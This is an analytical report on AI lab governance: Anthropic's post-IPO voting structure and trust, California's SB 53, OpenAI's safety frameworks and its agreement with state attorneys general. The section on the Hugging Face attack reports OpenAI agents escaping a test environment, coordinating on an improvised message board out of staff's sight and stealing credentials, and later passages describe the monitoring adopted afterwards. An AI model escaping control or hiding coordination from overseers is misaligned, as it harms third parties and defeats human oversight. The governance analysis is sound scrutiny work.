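Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), and its shares began trading on 19 November. The first confidential draft gave the founders no special share, and the trust held control, according to a deal lawyer's comparison of the drafts in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Anthropic added a special share for them in a later draft. It had asked its existing stockholders to approve the change in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

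The new structure has five classes of common stock, which Financial Express sets out in detail.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general stockholder matters, from a single share | None |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes most of the board | None |
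| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The Class F share keeps its 50.1% no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues. A majority of the founders decides how to vote it, and if they cannot agree, it votes in proportion to everyone else's shares. A founder can lose membership in Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The share's special power starts to wind down only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

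Anthropic did not change the trust's four seats, so this was a case of layering, but it did change how the other three are filled. Before the company went public, common stockholders elected two directors and investors holding preferred stock elected one. Class A and Class F stockholders now elect all three together, and the founders have a majority of those votes, so outside investors have lost the one seat they controlled.

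According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, the prospectus says the structure has no direct precedent among public companies. It also warns that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders.

### Who could remove the trust now

If the 85% rule still exists and the founders' 50.1% of the votes counts towards it, the other stockholders cannot remove the trust without the founders, because they hold only 49.9%. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, which is about 70% of the other stockholders' votes.

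The real figure could be higher, because the 2024 charter counted all outstanding votes and not just those cast, so a small investor who didn't vote would in effect be voting to keep the trust. If a fifth of the remaining votes went unused, the founders would need about 87% of the rest (34.9 / 39.9).

The founders' ordinary shares, however, reduce the support they would need from other shareholders. The holdings Financial Express lists for them add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options and shares they have yet to receive. If the founders held a hypothetical 10% of the Class A votes, they would need only about two-thirds of the votes held by others.

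Published accounts of the prospectus do not confirm that both rules apply. The Legal 500 says the founders' 50.1% covers everything put to stockholders. Financial Express and NDTV Profit limit it to general stockholder matters, which may not include a vote on abolishing the trust. None of the three gives a threshold for removing the trust.

Another reading would make removal easier for the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. On this reading, the founders might not need the public's votes. The employees would vote with their Class E shares, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely by how much of their stock they have pledged to charity. People who have given away much of their stock may care more about Anthropic's mission than a typical investor does, but they also work for the founders.

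The trust looks well protected against investors who want more profit and less caution. It is more exposed to the founders. They are the dominant group, and two of them run the company the trust is supposed to oversee. They would still need allies to abolish the trust, and trying to recruit any would reveal the attempt.

### What the trust has done, and what critics doubt

The trust's public record consists mostly of appointments. The trust was supposed to choose its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice of Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, until May 2024. Later choices include Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it stressed his experience bringing more than 35 new medicines to patients in a heavily regulated industry.

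Two of the original five trustees, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, had expertise in AI safety, and both had left by April 2024. The trust has since added Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. In 2026 Kingston counted only three trustees: Fontaine, Bernanke and the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health. Kingston thought the trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the risk of losing control of AI systems less well. Bernanke has, however, endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The trust looks to thezvi like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

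The trust's power lies in choosing directors, so their expertise matters. Directors who know how to run a regulated business may well insist on proper procedures and honest reporting, but they may be less able to judge whether a technical argument for weakening a safeguard is sound. They would then have to rely on the management that proposed the change.

Critics also object to the secrecy of the trust agreement. In *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything Anthropic's stockholders disliked. One worry was a clause that lets the company and some large, long-standing stockholders enforce the trust's terms, which might give them a way to control it. Stein-Perlman later reported hearing from an independent source that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break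 the rules. Stein-Perlman had not verified this but became less worried, and tentatively came to think the voting thresholds were reasonable. Stein-Perlman still wanted Anthropic to publish the agreement, or at least let a trusted outsider read it and report any serious concerns. The agreement was still not public in early October 2026, according to loops.

Anthropic defends the override by saying that the trust is an experiment and needs a way to fix mistakes. This is a good reason for having an override, but not for hiding its terms. Anthropic has also published praise from a departing trustee, Zachary Robinson, who said he was impressed by how well the leadership's commitment to safety had endured as the company grew. Unlike outside critics, Robinson had seen the arrangement from the inside, but a farewell message in a company announcement is unlikely to mention disagreements. The trust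 also exists in case the commitment he praised fails, and outsiders cannot judge how well the trust would work then without knowing who can overrule it.

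## California's SB 53 makes published safety policies enforceable

SB 53, which California enacted on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can sue those that don't, whereas Anthropic's voluntary policy has no outside enforcer. Developers still choose most of what their frameworks contain, and they can weaken them without anyone's permission.

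### What the law requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's full text. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The main duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

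A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models internally. The law is concerned with catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

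SB 53 lists subjects that a developer's framework must cover but sets few standards for them. For example, a developer must explain how it approaches outside assessment, but the law sets no minimum amount. Once a developer puts a promise in its framework, however, breaking that promise violates state law.

Other duties make breaches easier to detect. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments for internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

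The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, or whether a large developer is following its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

SB 53 gives special protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

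Civil penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the attorney general can sue to recover them. Members of the public can complain that a developer has ignored its framework, but they cannot enforce the framework in court.

### How a developer can lawfully weaken its framework

A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody outside the company has to agree to the change, and the law sets no test for whether the justification is good enough. A developer could replace a promise to stop training with a promise to consider stopping, and still comply by publishing the change and its honest reasons.

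The notice can also come after the change. Suppose a framework requires a month of outside testing. The developer deletes the requirement on 2 March, releases a model without that testing on 3 March, and publishes the new framework with its reasons on 1 April, 30 days after the change. It has met the deadline but may still have broken the law, because the framework on its website on 3 March required the tests. The statute does not specify whether the published version binds the developer until it publishes the next one. The report it must publish at release would also have to describe outside evaluators' involvement, so readers could notice the missing tests before the new framework appeared.

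The ban on misleading statements makes the justification partly enforceable. If a developer claims it dropped a test because the test was obsolete, when the real reason was that its new model failed, the attorney general could sue over the false explanation, perhaps with evidence from a whistleblower. But the attorney general has no comparable claim against a developer that admits it dropped the test to keep up with a competitor.

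The legislature anticipated that the law's definitions could become outdated. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the main ones, including the computing threshold. The legislature would still have to adopt the recommendations.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the first allegation

OpenAI already had a voluntary framework when SB 53 passed. Its *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025 version) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and sets two capability thresholds in each area. A model with High capability could significantly increase existing risks, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could create a new kind of threat, and it needs safeguards even during development.

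In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company had not applied the protections against misaligned models that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those protections only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had not found in GPT-5.3-Codex.

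The framework's text partly supports both sides. For models with High cybersecurity capability, it requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". The condition about autonomy is not in that requirement but in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. But an appendix lists several ways to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, including showing that it cannot carry out tasks autonomously. OpenAI's tests could therefore have helped it meet the requirement, but they do not show that the requirement never applied.

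The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocates who monitor OpenAI's restructuring, still described the violation only as one that "some have claimed", which suggests no authority had publicly ruled on it by then. California's suit against OpenAI in November was over a different event, the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face.

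### A second document for the law

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document to meet its legal duties. It is now OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework in the announcement as still "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic makes a similar division, with a separate compliance document that Williams and Freund identify as its Frontier Compliance Framework.

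Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's legal document a "watered-down version" of the voluntary one and lists four things the legal one lacks. The two texts mostly support these claims.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Critical capability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls | No explicit duty to halt development; no release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
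| Outside testing | OpenAI will use third parties if it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders | Approves threat models, and assesses capabilities and safeguards | Makes recommendations, with few defined responsibilities |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers significant new agents, and all models with Critical capability | Covers them "in some cases", for the risk that they evade oversight |

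The first difference is the most important. OpenAI copied the Critical thresholds for cybersecurity and biological weapons into the legal document almost word for word, renaming them Tier 3, but left out the instruction to halt. The legal document allows OpenAI to approve "continued development" where the remaining risk is acceptable, which might imply that development should stop where it is not, but an explicit instruction would be much easier for an attorney general to enforce.

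The critics are also right about outside testing, but OpenAI's change from "will" to "may" matters little because the original promise already depended on the company's own judgement. OpenAI now does more than either document requires. In November 2026 it announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as embedded assessors. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that this fell far short of the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that it expects to deepen them.

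The advisory group was also weaker than the critics implied in their list. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decisions and can act without consulting the group. The legal document refers readers to the appendix that sets out these arrangements, but it is unclear whether that reference makes the appendix enforceable.

OpenAI's legal document may not satisfy SB 53's requirements for internal models. The law requires a framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. "Including" suggests that this is one risk among several, but OpenAI's document addresses only that one, and only in some cases. The attorney general could argue that OpenAI has failed to publish a compliant framework, which is itself a violation.

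In other ways the legal document is broader. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the legal document uses the statute's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. The legal document also covers harmful manipulation, though OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory. Harmful manipulation is similar to the persuasion risks that OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The legal document also commits OpenAI to publishing its reasons for material changes, which the Preparedness Framework does not.

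### Lowering safeguards when a rival does

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework also contains an escape clause, which OpenAI did not carry over into the legal document. The clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, but it must first rigorously confirm what has happened. It must also meet three conditions:

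- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The first condition rests on the idea that one more poorly guarded model adds little danger if a similar one is already available. This is most plausible when anyone can download the existing model's weights, since determined attackers could use that model instead. It is less plausible if the rival sells access to only a few customers, because OpenAI would give the capability to many more people.

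The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it would do so between two developers that both adopted the clause. If one lowered its safeguards to just above the other's, the second could not use the clause to drop below the first. But a developer that has not adopted such a clause could have almost no safeguards, and being more protective than that requires very little. The first condition would then be the main constraint, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met it.

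Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions when OpenAI doesn't use the escape clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for a release, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. If that risk is higher, the group could accept weaker safeguards in an ordinary review, and OpenAI might never have to acknowledge an adjustment publicly. The effect would be similar to using the escape clause, but much harder for outsiders to notice.

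### The first model with Critical capability

OpenAI's own rule about halting development became relevant in August 2026. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its forthcoming model Astra. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let other work continue.

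Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. After the Hugging Face attack, the company had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It was still holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It formally classed Astra as Critical on 1 September and released the model two days later.

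Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised the safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI had written in the Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level, and it had not updated it. But an expectation is weaker than a commitment. The duty to halt also lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards, and OpenAI does not have to specify them in the framework itself. It can argue that it specified them in August and resumed training afterwards.

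That argument is weakest for the period around 7 August, when some work on Astra continued while OpenAI was still putting the controls in place. OpenAI had not yet formally classed the model as Critical, so the duty to halt may not have applied. The framework left that classification to OpenAI, so the company could influence when its duty began. The rule still seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI delayed valuable work and cited the framework as a reason, although the attack on Hugging Face gave it a strong motive to slow down anyway.

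The new requirements were stricter than the old ones. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

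OpenAI had not clearly put these requirements into a revised framework. On 18 August it promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. The company was still working on a framework to codify them. By 18 November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage of development, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

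These changes tightened OpenAI's practice, but a company can relax a practice described in a blog post more easily than a rule in its legal framework. If the monitoring rules stay outside that framework, OpenAI could probably drop them without publishing a justification under SB 53, as long as it didn't mislead the public about whether they were still in force.

### What a $1 million penalty adds

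For a company that just qualifies as a large developer, with revenue just over $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue, or roughly 17.5 hours of revenue. For a developer with revenue of $30 billion, the same penalty is about 17.5 minutes of revenue.

The invented developer from the earlier example, which used the formula pF + R > G, would gain $60 million by skipping its safety tests. Replacing the $40 million fine with SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation lowers the developer's expected loss, pF + R, from $65 million to $55.25 million, of which $55 million is damage to its reputation. The developer now gains by breaking its promise. Even if the penalty were certain, the loss would be only $56 million.

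The attorney general could seek a larger penalty by alleging several violations. At the same one-in-four chance, it would take more than 20 violations to deter the developer from breaking its promise. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so a court might treat a month of skipped tests as one violation or as many.

The law probably has more effect through the other terms. Whistleblower protection and mandatory reports raise p, the chance that the attorney general discovers a breach and can prove it. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could also damage its reputation far more than an accusation from an advocacy group. In the example, the company would keep its promise if the prospect of such a finding raised the expected reputational loss by $5 million, to $60 million. An increase of that size might be realistic for a company that sells to banks, hospitals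 or governments.

None of this deters a developer from skipping the tests if it amends its framework beforehand and publishes honest reasons for the change on time. Its reputation may also suffer less because it followed the rules for changing its promise.

### Driving promises out or setting a floor

The critics' comparison suggests that enforceability encourages weaker promises. Every specific commitment in an enforceable document adds legal risk, and SB 53 doesn't reward companies for covering more than the required subjects, so their lawyers have good reason to prefer "may" to "will". The timing fits this explanation, since OpenAI published its more cautious document about three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A similar complaint would be harder to bring under the new document, which doesn't tie specific safeguards to capability tiers. But OpenAI also uses the document to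 comply with European rules, so the dispute may not have been the reason for it.

But the law cannot explain all of OpenAI's vagueness. Months before SB 53 passed, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, said the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally did not state how confident OpenAI had to be in its safeguards. OpenAI also kept the voluntary Preparedness Framework after writing the legal one, and cited the voluntary one when it slowed work on Astra.

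SB 53 can also be read as setting a legal minimum that did not exist before. OpenAI's promise not to release a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable is vague, but breaking it could now lead to a lawsuit. The minimum matters most for developers that would otherwise have published little. When it passed the law, the legislature found that voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient across the industry, and a legal minimum also reaches companies that are not moved by concern for their reputation. OpenAI seems comfortable with the law. In June 2026 it proposed a federal framework that would codify SB 53 and similar state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. That could mean the law is workable, or that it places very little burden on OpenAI.

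The floor reading is the more convincing account of the law's effect so far, because OpenAI kept its stronger promises when it wrote the legal document. But if the Preparedness Framework is outside SB 53, OpenAI could later remove those promises, including the duty to halt development, without giving the public a reason.

SB 53 may still partly cover the Preparedness Framework. The law defines a frontier AI framework by what it does, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework appears to fit that description. The attorney general could argue that OpenAI must follow both documents and justify material changes to either. OpenAI would answer that the law requires only one framework and that it has named the one it uses. The ban on misleading statements is a safer basis for a case, because it covers any statement about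 how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI announced that it was following the Preparedness Framework while knowing it was not, the attorney general could sue without proving that the framework was legally binding.

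## OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware

SB 53 lets California's attorney general enforce a developer's promises but gives the state no say in what they are. The state did have a say when OpenAI wanted to restructure in October 2025, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object only after securing 20 concessions. Some of these protect safety decisions from commercial pressure more firmly than OpenAI's own frameworks do. But several last only as long as OpenAI's nonprofit keeps a special class of shares, which its board can give up.

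### What the restructuring removed

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. From 2019 the nonprofit controlled a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. Any profits above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, which was also to govern any AGI that OpenAI developed. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to hand the business to a public benefit corporation and leave the nonprofit with charitable work in fields such as health care and education. It dropped that plan in 2025 after both attorneys general intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

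The final version, completed on 28 October 2025, kept the nonprofit in control but removed the profit caps and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The foundation also received a warrant for more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition Not For Private Gain worried in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the warrant would encourage the nonprofit to favour speed when the public needed caution.

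The attorneys general had leverage because states oversee charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are everyone. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. Delaware's review took more than a year, and California's took about a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Delaware recorded its terms in a Statement of No Objection and California in a memorandum with the nonprofit, but the main commitments are the same.

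### What OpenAI agreed to

Directors of a public benefit corporation usually balance several interests, but the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain regards this as the most important concession. Under this rule, a director may not vote to release a risky model just because a delay would disappoint investors. Commercial interests can still influence decisions, however, because a director could argue that falling behind a careless rival would be bad for humanity as well as for revenue.

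The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company and the nonprofit also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. He receives the information its directors regularly receive and anything else they are told about safety.

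OpenAI has not published that contract or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company needs the committee's approval for a dangerous internal test or only for a release.

The nonprofit also holds the company's Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint directors and a power to remove them. Other stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes were proportional to the original stakes and the nonprofit opposed a removal, about 90% of the other votes would have to support the removal (66.7 / 74). The nonprofit would then choose the replacement.

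### Who has to agree to a change

California's memorandum contains four different procedures.

| What OpenAI needs | For which changes |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit's written approval | Amending the company's governance guidelines or its mission; selling the company or material assets; issuing more Class N shares; creating other shares that vote on directors, with some exceptions; changing the charter or bylaws in ways that particularly harm the Class N holder |
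| 21 days' written notice to the attorney general | A change of control; a change to the company's mission; a charter amendment that ends the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces Class N rights; moving either headquarters out of California |
| "Advance notice" to the attorney general, with no set period | Material changes to the Safety and Security Committee's authority |
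| Written consent of both the nonprofit and the attorney general | Ending the memorandum |

The attorney general's consent is needed only to end the memorandum. The nonprofit decides on the other changes and must give the state advance notice of only some of them.

The agreement protects the authority of the committee that can halt a release less than it protects the location of the headquarters. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice, with all the material facts, before agreeing to move the headquarters out of California, but it could give one day's notice before changing the committee's authority. The attorney general would have an argument against a drastic change, because OpenAI also promised that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases. Notice alone would not entitle the nonprofit to abolish that power, but it might be enough for a narrower change, such as exempting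 minor model updates from review.

The memorandum has no procedure for some terms. For example, the 21-day list does not mention removing the mission-only rule from the company's charter, although the attorney general could argue that removing it would change the mission. OpenAI stated in the memorandum that the charter "contains" the rule, so it might claim that it was only describing the structure on the day of the restructuring. The attorney general probably has the better argument, since requiring both signatures to end the memorandum would achieve little if OpenAI could undo it term by term.

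The OpenAI Charter, a separate statement of principles, is less secure. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project with similar values that comes close to building AGI first. The memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use. But *Not For Private Gain* notes that the Charter's promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it is not there.

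### Giving up the Class N shares

The nonprofit keeps its control of the company and its approval rights only while it holds Class N stock. The memorandum leaves the decision to give up that stock "in the control of the NFP Board", the nonprofit's board. Nothing public suggests that the board plans to do so. But *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 for a stock market listing. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit will keep its powers after a listing.

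Suppose that in early 2027 OpenAI's bankers tell the company that investors would pay more if stockholders elected the directors. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If a simple majority is enough, those nine could give up the stock without the other two. They would still have to justify the decision as good for the mission, perhaps by arguing that the nonprofit would receive more ordinary shares in exchange and could fund more charitable work.

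The nonprofit would then need to decide whether it had to notify the attorney general. Giving up Class N stock is not named on the 21-day list, but the obvious reading is that it would count as a change of control, because the memorandum treats the power to appoint directors as part of control. The list would clearly apply if OpenAI abolished the share class by amending its charter. If the nonprofit simply surrendered its shares, OpenAI's lawyers would have some room to argue that the list did not apply.

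Assume that the nonprofit gives notice, and that its email arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday 26 February. Messages received after 5 p.m. count from the next business day, so the notice period starts on Monday 1 March and the nonprofit can agree to the change on 22 March. During those three weeks the attorney general could take several steps:

- Reject the notice as incomplete if it omits a material fact, such as what the nonprofit will receive in exchange. An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so the 21 days would not have started.
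- Demand further information and hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.
- Negotiate for new conditions, as both states did in 2025.
- Ask a court to stop the change, on the grounds that the nonprofit's directors are breaching their duty to the mission or giving away a valuable charitable asset too cheaply.

The attorney general could not simply refuse. In court, OpenAI would cite the sentence that leaves the decision to the nonprofit's board. The attorney general would reply that the board must still decide in the interests of the mission, and that the state expressly reserved all its rights. This is a reasonable case, but the state would have only three weeks to prepare it, whereas the original review took about 18 months. If the state's consent were required, the state could take as long as it needed, and OpenAI would have to persuade it.

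If the change went ahead, stockholders could choose the company's directors, and the company could change its mission without the nonprofit's approval. The nonprofit might also no longer have to give the 21-day notice, which it owes only before "consenting" to a change. Without an approval right, it might have nothing to consent to, unless voting its ordinary shares counted as consent. The nonprofit is also the only OpenAI entity party to the memorandum, and its promises about the company's conduct would be harder to keep once it no longer controlled the company.

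The committee's powers do not depend on Class N stock, so they would formally survive. But if the company ignored the committee, the nonprofit would have to sue for breach of contract, whereas today it can replace the company's directors.

### The first year

The committee has used its powers. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested two delays of model releases. He said that its requests for more information had also caused delays at other times, and that nobody had pushed back. Kolter was under oath and in a position to know, but little is public about when or why the delays happened. The lack of resistance may mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked it to give up much.

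OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have a second director serving only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review of the agreement's first year. The appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's version of the commitment, which requires two such directors. California's version refers to a "current" director, which could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the company's board. That would have reduced the overlap between the boards more. *OpenAI Report Card*, though harshly critical of the company, counts the commitment as met.

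The memorandum requires OpenAI to report publicly on its progress towards its mission "at least annually", which suggests a deadline of about 28 October 2026 for the first report. Not For Private Gain had found no report by early September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since.

The two boards are still almost identical. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board judges whether a director's outside interests compromise that independence. In Tsebelis's terms, the nonprofit is a veto player whose position is very close to the company's. The committee's position is a little further from the company's, because Kolter has no seat on the company's board.

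The committee also seems to have little staff support. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety". The memorandum requires the company to provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board has the final say if the two disagree. *OpenAI Report Card* overstates this when it claims that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff the committee properly. The nonprofit could demand staff for the committee, but there is no sign that its board has done so.

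Critics also accuse OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) reported that the company dropped the word "safely" when it restructured. But the memorandum protects the mission as worded in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so new wording elsewhere would not breach the agreement. Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since the restructuring.

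### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, the agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the weekend-long attack, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

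The decisions to continue testing in June and resume it in July were about safety, so the mission-only rule should have applied if either decision reached the company's directors. The unpublished contract determines whether the committee had to approve them. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack, but it hasn't said whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs.

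The power to halt a release could not have prevented this attack, because the harm occurred during testing. Kolter's right to information is also limited to what the company's directors receive. If staff did not tell the directors about the message board, Kolter would not have learned of it through that right. A committee of part-time directors could hardly have found it on its own.

Not For Private Gain rates the company as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, partly because of the attack. The attack is strong evidence of poor safety practice but weaker evidence that directors broke the rule, because people who care only about the mission can still underestimate a risk. To prove a breach, the attorney general would probably need records of what the directors knew and discussed.

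### California goes to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). On 16 November the state sued the Foundation and the company. This was the first state lawsuit over the attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

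The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that they had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI had recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that these were incidents the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

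The lawsuit does not appear to rely on the memorandum. The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law. Press accounts describe claims under those two laws and do not mention a claim for breach of the memorandum. California could have brought similar claims against a developer that had never made an agreement with the state.

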